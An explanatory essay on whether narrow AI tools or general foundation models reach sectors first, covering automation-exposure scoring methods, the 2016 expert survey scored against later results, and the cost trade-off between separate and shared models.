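# Narrow AI tools, general AI systems and the pace of adoption across sectors

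## The claim that narrow tools come first, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work each can do. A spam filter only sorts email, while a chat assistant can use the same underlying model to draft a letter, fix a spreadsheet formula and explain a clause in a lease. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how the broad kind of system relates to the narrow kind. This matters in practice because a hospital that expects a stream of single-purpose tools will plan differently from one that expects a single system able to do most of its desk work.

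The common expectation that narrow AI tools will come first combines two claims. The first is that each sector, such as medicine, transport or law, will get tools for its own tasks before any general system exists. The second is that a general system will arise by joining those narrow skills. Either claim could be true without the other. Every sector could adopt narrow tools, and the general system could still come from a single model trained on a bit of everything. Engineers could also assemble a general system from narrow tools in a laboratory before most sectors had bought any. Evidence that tools arrived sector by sector therefore supports only the first claim.

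Scott, Solórzano and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*, built a forecast on this expectation. They added AI to International Futures, a University of Denver computer model that forecasts development in 186 countries. They scored six narrow technologies out of 10 for 2015. Machine learning and computer vision each got 3, natural language processing and the Internet of Things (networked everyday devices) each got 2, and robotics and reasoning each got 1. Each score then grows at its own rate. Once reasoning reaches 5 and the other five reach 10, the forecast switches to general AI, with a machine IQ of about 60. On the central path, this happens between 2040 and 2050.

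Scott and colleagues describe this as a "bottom-up" forecast, in which the narrow technologies improve, become more integrated and so produce general AI. But they assume the integration. Their model has variables for the level and growth of each technology and for machine IQ, but none for how well the technologies are integrated, which the second part of the claim depends on most. They also estimated the starting scores and growth rates themselves.

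### Systems, tasks and occupations

A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or a few closely related tasks, such as the number-plate reader at a car-park barrier. General capability is the ability of one system to do most cognitive tasks people do without being rebuilt for each one, much as a capable new colleague can take minutes, check a budget and learn the booking software. Much of the literature calls a system with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud.

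A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as checking a prescription for a wrong dose. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A pharmacist checks doses, but also advises customers, orders stock and is responsible for mistakes. "AI has reached pharmacy" can therefore mean that a program does one of these tasks or that it does nearly all of them. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford whose "employment test" Scott and colleagues cite, used the second meaning as his standard for general AI, requiring a machine to be able to do almost all the ordinary tasks people do at work.

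### Why the claim looked natural in the 2010s

In 2016, the expectation that narrow tools would come first closely matched how people built AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a Stanford-based review written by seventeen experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no "general purpose" AI in any of the approaches it considered. It reported that each application took years of focused research and its own careful construction, and that progress was uneven both within and among the eight domains it studied.

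AI tools were narrow because developers trained each model on examples of one kind of input paired with one kind of answer. Typical cases listed by Scott and colleagues include a model that detects whether a picture contains a face and another that predicts from a loan application whether the borrower will repay, and nothing in the first is useful for the second. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that even within vision, networks for recognising faces were still distinct from those for classifying images or dividing a scene into objects. He proposed reaching broad capability by combining many such services. In the same year, Radford and colleagues (2019), introducing OpenAI's language model GPT-2, described the machine learning systems of the time as "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists".

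Anyone extrapolating from this would expect sectors to acquire tools one at a time, as each tool justified the years of work it took. And if every existing skill had its own model, combining models was the obvious way to get a broader system. These expectations were reasonable, but they depended on current practice continuing.

### What foundation models changed

A foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The model behind a chat assistant is a familiar example. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and described how such models came about.

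The important change was in the training task. Labelled examples are expensive because people have to write the labels. Self-supervised learning avoids most of that cost by taking both the question and the answer from the same raw material. For example, developers hide a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the original text provides the correct answer. To do this well across a huge body of text, a model has to learn a lot about grammar, subject matter and the way people write. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means adapting it to a particular task with comparatively little further training. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It could sometimes do a task from a written description alone, although nobody had trained it specifically to work that way or expected it to.

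Bommasani and colleagues describe the use of one trained model for many applications as the latest step in a longer trend. From the 1990s, machine learning let many applications use the same learning algorithm. From about 2010, deep learning let them use the same network design. After 2018 they began to share the trained model itself, and by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models.

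This reverses the expected order, because developers build the broad model first and make the narrow tool from it. It counts against the second part of the claim, since these models got their breadth from one training run on varied data, not from joining finished tools. But it doesn't refute that part, because the term "foundation model" refers to how a system was made, and a system made that way can still fall far short of general capability, which concerns what it can do. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was a foundation model that still needed fine-tuning for each job. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly because such a model is unfinished. How much more work a model needs in each sector, and who pays for it, are separate questions from how it got its breadth.

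### Capability, product, adoption and diffusion

"AI can translate" and "translators use AI" are claims about different things, and machine translation at Google shows how many steps lie between them.

Capability means that a system can do the task at all, usually under test conditions. Google began its neural network project in 2011, according to Scott and colleagues, and Drexler notes that by 2016 its research systems had reportedly come close to human quality in translation. A product is a capability packaged for other people to use. Google took that step in 2016, five years after the project began, when it rebuilt its public Translate service on neural networks.

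Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the technology. A tourist adopts machine translation by pointing a phone at a menu, and an exporter by running foreign customers' emails through it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the reorganisation of work around it. A translation agency that installs the software on every desk but still pays its staff to translate each document from scratch has adopted the tool, though diffusion has hardly begun there. The tool becomes routine once the agency has its staff correct machine drafts, changes what it charges per word and hires for editing skill.

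Some technologies go through these steps less visibly. When Google added BERT to its search engine, which Bommasani and colleagues credit with 4 billion users, those people began using a foundation model without deciding to, because the company had upgraded a product they already used. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI presumably miss much of this use. In medicine, by contrast, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel reported in 2016 that clinical applications had been slow to leave the computer science laboratory. It pointed to policy, regulatory and commercial obstacles and to the need to win the trust of doctors and patients, none of which a better model would have removed.

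### "General" is a matter of degree

Most attempts to measure generality suggest that there will be no particular day when "the general system" arrives, although the claim's wording implies one. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, first presented in 2023, rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes the performance levels as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this still leaves breadth with only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they proposed five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

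Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further and propose replacing the single grade with a profile of abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and would test a system on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but fall below the median at learning. The example profiles are hypothetical because the paper proposes a method of measurement, and they warn that such tests cannot replace trials in the workflow where a system will run.

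*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models against a well-educated adult across ten domains, and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models have since had successors, so the differences between domains are now more useful than the totals. The models did well in knowledge-heavy domains but had severe deficits in long-term memory storage.

An average can hide that kind of gap, which is the complaint of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Its remedy is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the general form is

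M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

and the lower the exponent, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Take one system that scores 50 in all ten domains and another that scores 90 in five and 10 in the other five. At *p* = 1, the ordinary average, both get 50. As *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) the uneven system drops to 30, and at *p* = −1 it drops to 18, while the even one stays at 50 throughout. So the same test results can make a system look half general or barely general at all, depending on a choice of arithmetic.

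"General" also has an older meaning in psychology, where general intelligence refers to the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. On a set of four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train specifically for step-by-step reasoning. That drop would mean specialisation was returning among models described as general. The samples are tiny, however (eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one), and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

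### Order, pace and three rival sequences

If generality comes in degrees, whether narrow tools or general systems came first depends partly on how general a system must be to qualify. If any model that can attempt many tasks from a written description qualifies, general systems date from about 2020, before many sectors had useful tools of their own. Under a definition that requires the whole range of human cognitive work, they arrived much later, if they have arrived at all. Anyone testing the claim has to set the threshold before looking at the dates.

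The pace of adoption is also separate from how general a system is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI could transform society without reaching human-level cognition. They compare it with general purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up with many uses across the economy. Electricity is their standard example. It is "general" because it has many uses, though it has no cognitive ability. Such technologies often raise productivity only after long delays, once people have made many complementary inventions. A very capable general model could therefore exist while most firms use no AI, so low adoption is not evidence that no such model exists. A sector could also use many narrow systems when no general system is close to being built.

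That leaves three sequences to set against the record:

1. Narrow tools, then a general system. Sector tools arrive first and general capability comes from joining them, whether inside one model or, in the hypothesis called patchwork AGI, across a network of agents none of which has it alone. This needs both the right dates and evidence that joining works.
2. A general model, then sector tools built on it. Breadth comes from training on broad data, and most new tools in medicine, law or finance turn out to be adaptations of a few foundation models.
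3. Both at once, at different speeds in different sectors. Some fields keep improving their narrow systems while others go straight to general models. Almost any history can fit this one after the fact, so it is worth something only if it can say in advance which sectors will go which way.

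## Predicting which tasks and sectors AI will reach first

For about twenty years, economists and AI researchers have been predicting which work machines will take over first, mostly by scoring tasks for how easily a machine could do them. These scores rank tasks but don't estimate when machines will do them. Surveys of AI researchers do give dates, and a detailed one from 2016 is now old enough to check against what has happened.

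### From tasks to sectors

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares the main scoring methods in a review whose newest sources date from 2023. Most of them begin with O*NET, a US database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation calls for. The forecaster gives every task an automatability score, say from 0 (a machine is no help) to 1 (a machine can do all of it). Averaging the scores of a job's tasks, weighted by how much of the job each one takes up, gives a score for the occupation. Averaging over a sector's occupations, weighted by how many people work in each, gives a score for the sector:

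*S* = Σₒ *e*ₒ × (Σₜ *w*ₒₜ × *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the score of task *t*, *w*ₒₜ is that task's share of occupation *o*, and *e*ₒ is the occupation's share of the sector's workers.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 60% of the week entering and reconciling figures, which scores 0.9, and 40% answering clients' questions, which scores 0.3. Averaged by time, the occupation scores 0.66. A plumber who spends 90% of the week on repairs, which score 0.1, and 10% on invoices, which score 0.9, gets 0.18. A sector with three bookkeepers for every seven plumbers scores 0.32, so the forecast is that AI will reach it later than a sector of mostly bookkeepers.

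Task scores are hard to get right and hard to interpret. Economists distinguish between a machine doing a task outright, making the worker faster at it, and lowering the skill it requires. Epoch AI found that much of the scoring literature doesn't separate these, so a score of 0.66 might mean that two-thirds of a job disappears or that all of it gets somewhat quicker. Most methods also score only what is technically possible and ignore cost, regulation and the effort of rearranging work. The task lists also go out of date, because a firm that automates part of a job usually changes the rest.

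### Frey and Osborne's order of 2013

Before modern AI, the standard way to predict which tasks computers would take over was to ask whether the tasks were routine. Autor and colleagues (2003) counted a task as routine if it could be done by following explicit rules, and predicted that computers would replace people in routine work and complement them in everything else. This prediction fitted the labour market of the time, but it fitted less well once machine learning began to handle tasks for which nobody could write down the rules.

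Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the first general scores for AI in 2013. They asked AI researchers whether technology could fully automate each of 70 occupations in the near future. They then fitted a regression to predict those answers from nine O*NET skill ratings and applied it to all the other occupations. The nine ratings covered three areas where they thought AI was making little progress: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The less a job required these abilities, the sooner they expected it to be automated. Telemarketers, insurance underwriters and hand sewers ranked near the top for automation risk, and recreational therapists and emergency management directors near the bottom.

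Frey and Osborne's best-known result was that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. That figure depends heavily on treating an occupation as a single unit, but one underwriter may process standard forms while another negotiates with brokers. Arntz and colleagues (2016) kept their scores but combined them with a survey of what individual workers do. Few people had jobs made up almost wholly of automatable tasks, and the high-risk share fell to 9% across the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies.

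Of the three bottlenecks, creative intelligence now looks like a poor guide to which jobs AI will reach last, since scores built around language models put journalists and mathematicians among the most exposed workers. Manipulation has held up better. The method was vulnerable to this kind of change because the researchers were judging the technology of 2013, and the regression extended their judgement to every other job.

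### How far the scores disagree

Later methods tried to rely less on general impressions of what AI can do. Webb (2019) extracted verb–noun pairs from AI patents and looked for the same pairs in task descriptions, on the theory that inventors patent what they expect to sell. Felten and colleagues (2021) linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each occupation needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers use a 23-item questionnaire to rate how suitable work activities were for machine learning. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked both people and GPT-4 whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes, and the two sets of answers largely agreed.

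These are some of the jobs that Epoch AI lists towards the two ends of each ranking:

| Method | Basis of the score | More automatable | Less automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Researchers' opinions, extended by regression | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Questionnaire on suitability for machine learning | Concierges, mechanical drafters, credit authorisers | Massage therapists, archaeologists |
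| Webb | Overlap with AI patents | Clinical laboratory technicians, optometrists | Food preparation workers, mail carriers |
| Felten and colleagues | Benchmarks linked to abilities | Genetic counsellors, actuaries | Dancers, masons |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Task at least twice as fast with a language model | Mathematicians, accountants, journalists | Physical jobs, by definition |

The measures also disagree about occupations between the extremes. Epoch AI compared the measures with published data, occupation by occupation. Of the AI measures, Felten's and Brynjolfsson's agreed best, yet one explained only 8% of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.28). The remaining pairs of AI measures were uncorrelated. Ranking sectors by patents would therefore give an order almost unrelated to one based on benchmarks. Webb's patent-based scores, for instance, put farming and mining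 high and office work low, probably because patents from before generative AI often covered tasks like sorting agricultural products.

The AI measures agree that managers and professionals are more exposed than older studies of automation suggested, but it is difficult to say which ranking is best. Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) found that companies with more exposed jobs advertised more AI roles and fewer of the exposed jobs. This held for Webb's and Felten's scores and, less robustly, for Brynjolfsson's. The three rankings barely agree, so they can't all be the right order, but each may reflect a different part of AI's effect. The hiring data don't show how to combine those parts.

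These scores don't include dates, so "first" could mean next year or 2050. Methods that do give dates rely on asking people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at three machine learning conferences in 2018 what share of human tasks AI could automate. The typical answer was about 20% at the time and 60% within ten years, but individual ten-year estimates ranged from 10% to 100%.

### An order of technologies

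The International Futures forecast by Scott and colleagues also gives dates, but for technologies rather than tasks or sectors. They based the growth rate of each narrow index on benchmark results, market forecasts and, where available, counts of academic papers. On the central path, the Internet of Things reaches 9 out of 10 around 2038 and computer vision gets close to 10 around 2040. Robotics and natural language processing take until about 2050. Reasoning is the slowest, which delays the switch to general AI.

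The narrow indices affect the general one, but not the reverse. After the switch, machine IQ rises with the reasoning index. It reaches the human average between 2046 and 2050 and approaches 180, which Scott and colleagues call superintelligence, by 2090. In one pair of scenarios, general AI arrives in about 2030 if the pace doubles and about 2051 if it halves. In another pair, which keeps the same end point, it arrives between 2035 and 2038 if the speed is 50% higher and in the mid-2060s if it is 50% lower.

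The central dates are hard to reconcile with the model's own rule. General AI is supposed to require a score of 10 in language and robotics, and neither reaches 10 before about 2050, yet the forecast has general AI arriving as early as 2040. The definitions of a 10 also already include much of the step from narrow to general AI. In machine learning, a 10 means being able to learn almost any task as well as a person. In robotics, it means coping with a wide range of tasks for which nobody has trained the robot. A system that can do those things is already fairly general.

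The model poorly predicted where language would fall in the order. Scott and colleagues called fully automated transcription and translation "a distant dream" and placed language last, with robotics. The model also doesn't predict the order of sectors, because they left its connections to the rest of the simulated economy for later work. A rise in the vision index therefore changes nothing in health or transport.

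### Thirty-two tasks with dates

A fairer test needs tasks specific enough that people can later check whether a machine has done them. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported a survey that asked about 32 such tasks. In May and June 2016 they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so each task received between 24 and 52 answers.

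The survey asked researchers when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Taken together, the researchers gave even odds that AI could beat the best Angry Birds players after 3 years and fold laundry as well as a shop assistant after 5.6. The equivalent estimates were 8 years for translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, 9.6 for writing a good high-school history essay, 33 for writing a *New York Times* bestseller and 43.4 for producing publishable mathematical research. They expected 20 of the 32 tasks to become feasible within ten years.

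The survey's forecasts depended a good deal on how the questions were worded, which limits what anyone can infer from a single date. Half the researchers estimated the year by which a task would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability by a given year. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first group expected even odds of an AI-written Top 40 song after 10 years, while the second gave it a 27.5% chance in the same period. Answers to the broadest questions differed even more. The researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years but on automating every occupation only after 122, although doing every task would seem to include doing every job.

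Expert surveys are also limited by who answers them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection among their known weaknesses, since optimists about a field may be more willing to reply. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of nonrespondents and found mostly small differences, though the respondents were more junior, with 8.6 years in the field against 11.1.

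### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked which of the 32 tasks AI had achieved by February 2023. A task counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could build the system within a year, so Levermore compared the results with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. Their forecasts implied about 9 successes, and Levermore counted 10.

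That total could hide a lot of wrong guesses that cancel out, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the standard measure for forecasts given as probabilities. For *n* forecasts it is

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Levermore counted the researchers as giving a 90% chance to winning the World Series of Poker and judged that AI could do it, which costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. They got only 10% for transcribing noisy speech as well as a person, which Levermore also counted as achieved, and that costs 0.81. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33. The researchers scored 0.21.

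Levermore then tested the pace and the order of the forecasts separately. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all the forecasts had been 1.5 times later, and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times sooner, so the researchers had the overall speed about right. To test the order, Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks. This gave a score of 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest.

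That is probably too generous, because the 0.31 comes from a single, unlucky random shuffle. The average across all possible shuffles of Levermore's forecasts and verdicts is about 0.27. Between 5% and 11% of them do at least as well as the researchers did, depending on whether the four tasks given less than a 10% chance count as 0% or 10%. A forecaster who gave every task the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers showed some skill, but not much. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks they thought at least as likely as not, and six of the 24 they thought less likely.

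The verdicts are also partly a matter of opinion. Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of successes. Two days after publication, Levermore reversed the verdicts on the video game StarCraft and on explaining game moves, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Readers also argued about the history essay. Levermore had marked it as not achieved because nobody had shown an unedited ChatGPT essay getting high marks, but later thought that GPT-4, released the following month, probably met the standard.

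### Where the list stands in 2026

The largest known forecasting error is for the Putnam competition, a mathematics exam for North American undergraduates on which many good students score close to zero. In 2016, researchers who were asked for a date gave even odds that AI would match the best entrants by 2051. Those asked for probabilities gave a 5% chance of this happening within ten years.

It took less than ten years. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human got 90. The system wrote a proof, checked it 64 times and revised it for up to 16 rounds. That exam was a year old, so its solutions could have been in the training data. The December 2025 exam avoids this problem because the start-up Axiom received the questions from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026)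 reports that the company's system solved all 12 problems, 8 of them within the exam time, and wrote the proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

Other developers have since matched that result. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system that also solved all 12 problems, in a total of 822 minutes, against 2,682 for Axiom's system and 3,889 for a third. Human entrants get six hours, so it is unclear whether these systems would have beaten the best students under the contest's time limit, though the survey's wording set no limit. *LEAP* also shows how much performance depends on the system built around the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to write complete formal proofs directly, solved none of the 12 in 128 attempts at each. On a collection of 672 older Putnam problems, the best system had solved 668 by January 2026, at an average cost of $68, according to *A Minimal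 Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

AI is further along in research mathematics than the survey expected, but the evidence is less clear-cut. The task was to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems. The researchers who gave dates gave this even odds of happening within 50 years. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported in May that five journals had accepted proofs by Axiom's system. However, people had written the articles and supplied the problems, so this covers only part of the task. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes them as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical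 olympiad.

The results for translation and laundry folding are harder to update. The researchers who gave dates expected even odds on laundry folding by about the end of 2021. Levermore judged in February 2023 that no machine could yet do it as well and as fast as a shop worker, so it is late regardless of any progress since. The date for translation was mid-2023, so when Levermore judged that machines couldn't yet do that either, it was neither early nor late. That judgment predates GPT-4. The translation task also set a high bar, since it covered most kinds of text in most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Machine translation affected the market before it met that bar, so the date of human parity would have been a poor guide for a translator planning a career. Epoch AI cites a study by Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), who found that the value of online translation jobs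 fell by about 30% in the language pairs where Google had introduced neural translation in 2016 and 2017.

### What the misses have in common

Levermore concluded that AI had reached text and code tasks earlier than predicted, and games and robotics tasks later. The exact wording of the tasks suggests a more specific pattern. By 2023, AI could do six tasks that the researchers had given less than an even chance of being achieved by then: transcribing speech, reconstructing a scene from video, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game. All six have text or images as their output and set no limit on how much data the system can learn from, and the Putnam exam fits the same pattern.

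The four tasks that were late despite at least even odds were StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games and laundry. All of them require a system to act, see what happens and act again. Three also had an extra constraint: the StarCraft system had only a video of the screen, the Atari system had only 20 minutes of practice, and the laundry robot had to keep up with a shop worker. Poker arrived on time, so being a game was not the problem. The researchers seem to have judged a task's difficulty partly by how hard people find it, and people find the Putnam much harder than folding a shirt.

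The tasks that AI reached early were also related. The survey gave Python code, factual questions and open-ended questions separate dates, which made sense when each would have needed its own system. A single language model can do all of them, so the errors in the forecasts for text tasks were linked. This link is not visible when tasks are scored one at a time. It could matter a great deal for sectors, because law, accountancy and journalism are otherwise very different but all involve a lot of reading and writing.

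Some of the late tasks may have been feasible before any laboratory demonstrated them. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, while Levermore could count only what laboratories had done and announced. If the best-funded laboratories lost interest in Angry Birds once language models became successful, the task may have been feasible for years without anyone proving it. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, because a machine that could do it would have obvious buyers.

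Repeating the surveys hasn't clearly made the forecasts more accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. But when the survey was repeated in 2022, Alexander (2023) found in *Through a glass darkly* that respondents often gave future dates for things AI could already do. More recently, Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

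## The cost of one model per task against one model for many

Cost has a large effect on how often a single model will take over tasks that once seemed to need separate systems, as happened with writing code and answering factual questions. If every task needs its own model, automation can spread only as fast as someone is willing to pay for the next model. An expensive model that can serve many tasks requires most of the spending at the start, and each further task then costs comparatively little.

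### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's 2019 account describes general intelligence in terms of services. A service is anything an AI system does for its users, such as translating a letter or recognising speech, however engineers build it. Developing a new service is also a service, and it includes working out what the client wants, suggesting designs, training and testing a system, and upgrading it after feedback. Drexler would call a pool of services generally intelligent if together they can handle almost any request and build any service that is missing, even if no single system in the pool is generally intelligent.

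He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A face recogniser is a small tile, a broad language system is a large one, and the gaps are tasks that no service covers yet. When a request falls into a gap, a development service trains something to fill it, so only the first request is slow and expensive. Engineers could match requests to tiles by representing every task and service as a list of numbers, with similar ones close together, and picking the nearest service. Alibaba already recommended products this way, across billions of items and customers.

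Drexler expected the component systems to be fairly narrow because he doubted that any one network design would be best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. He thought developers could start from a network trained for a neighbouring task instead of building each one from nothing. How fast these narrow systems spread therefore depends on how much of the development cost this reuse saves.

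### Hanson's many small pieces

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, discussed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He distinguished the question of how many tasks a single service must cover because splitting them up would be inefficient from the question of whether progress arrives in a few large advances or many small ones. He expects most services and most advances to be small.

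In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson bases his view of AI progress on the history of other technologies. The speed and efficiency of each year's best railway locomotive since about 1800, for example, rose mainly in small steps. Academic citations follow a similar pattern, with the most-cited papers receiving only a modest share of the total. He likewise expected intelligence to be a large set of tools, none of them fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. He therefore thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but said that seeing single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would shift his view.

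Hanson reasons about the size of AI services by comparing them with companies. A company tends to make for itself whatever it has to coordinate closely with its main decisions, and to buy the rest. That is one reason economies haven't merged into a few giant firms, as Marx expected they would. The critics he quotes doubted that the comparison would hold. Rohin Shah agreed that collections of services would come first, because they need less computing power, but expected a single system trained as a whole to beat them at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic argued that merging services would be cheaper if many of them needed similar abilities.

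Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update*, after large models had begun to do well on what he called an "impressively wide range of tasks". He kept his view, noting that these systems were still far from replacing people in much of their work and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has likewise described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in many small ways.

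But many small improvements can go into the same model, and each may help with hundreds of tasks. One model could therefore serve many sectors even if progress is gradual, so Hanson's locomotive example doesn't show whether AI will reach those sectors one at a time. Language models supported the argument about similar abilities more strongly. Translating a contract, summarising it and answering a question about it all require grammar, vocabulary and some knowledge of the world, and a developer can now pay just once to train a model in them.

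### Barnett's objection and the break-even point

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, turned this into an objection to Drexler's view. He took Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing power, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. This approach made sense when training budgets were tiny, as most still were in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when a model needs around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to be useful.

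The comparison needs four quantities. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *c* the cost of a separate model for one task, *F* the cost of training a shared model, and *a* the last-mile cost, meaning the cost of adapting the shared model to one particular use. The two approaches then cost

separate models: *N* × *c*

shared model: *F* + *N* × *a*

Each task costs *c* − *a* less with the shared model, and those savings have to cover *F*. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

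*N* > *F* / (*c* − *a*)

provided that *a* is smaller than *c*. If adapting the shared model costs as much as building a new one, sharing never pays.

Barnett's hypothetical figures are $1 trillion for each separate model, $999 billion for the shared one and $1 billion for each adaptation. The two approaches break even at 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1 task, and the shared model is far cheaper from the second task on. The last column below raises the adaptation cost to $500 billion and keeps his other figures.

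| Tasks automated | Separate models | Shared model, last mile $1 billion | Shared model, last mile $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.499 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $1.999 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $5.999 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $50.999 trillion |

With the higher last-mile cost, sharing a model is still cheaper from the second task onwards, and at 100 tasks it saves almost half the money. But it no longer changes the pace of adoption much, because each new task costs another $500 billion and companies would again start with the most valuable ones. The break-even point shows whether a shared model is worth building, but the last-mile cost largely determines how quickly its uses spread. Once someone has paid for the shared model, a task is worth automating if the benefit exceeds *a*.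 A task worth $10 billion would be worth automating at Barnett's figure but not at the higher one.

Barnett concluded that AI could go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, in one large "lump", which is the opposite of what Hanson expects. This follows only if the last mile is cheap for nearly every task and the shared model arrives more or less at once. Barnett doubted the second condition because each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was more general than the one before. He guessed that developers would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything people do. On this view, *F* is a series of increasingly large costs, each of which makes it possible to automate more tasks.

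Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In his own reassessment, also from 2023, he accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection, though he didn't think it decisive. He also observed that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which makes them cheaper and more reliable, so on this view generality makes specialising easier.

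That is a fair description of how companies use foundation models, and it doesn't undermine the services framework, partly because the framework describes what systems do for their users, not how they are built. Thousands of separately trained models would fit it, and so would thousands of adaptations of one model. But the two approaches have very different costs, and Barnett's objection is about those costs.

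### What the last mile costs

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes three costs for a company that adapts a language model through a provider's service. The company first pays to turn its own records into clean examples from its field. It then uploads them to the provider, which bears the computing cost and charges a training fee, usually based on the volume of data. After that, the company pays each time it uses the model.

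Choosing how to adapt the model can also be expensive, because there are many combinations of model, method and settings, and the obvious way to compare them is to try them all. *COSMOS* (2025) proposes predicting the results instead, using small trial runs and a cheap stand-in for the full model. In a rough case study based on OpenAI's prices for fine-tuning GPT-4o, this saved $939,830 and cut the cost by a factor of 24.7, which implies a fall from about $980,000 to about $40,000. Better methods can therefore greatly reduce *a* for a given task, even if the underlying model doesn't improve.

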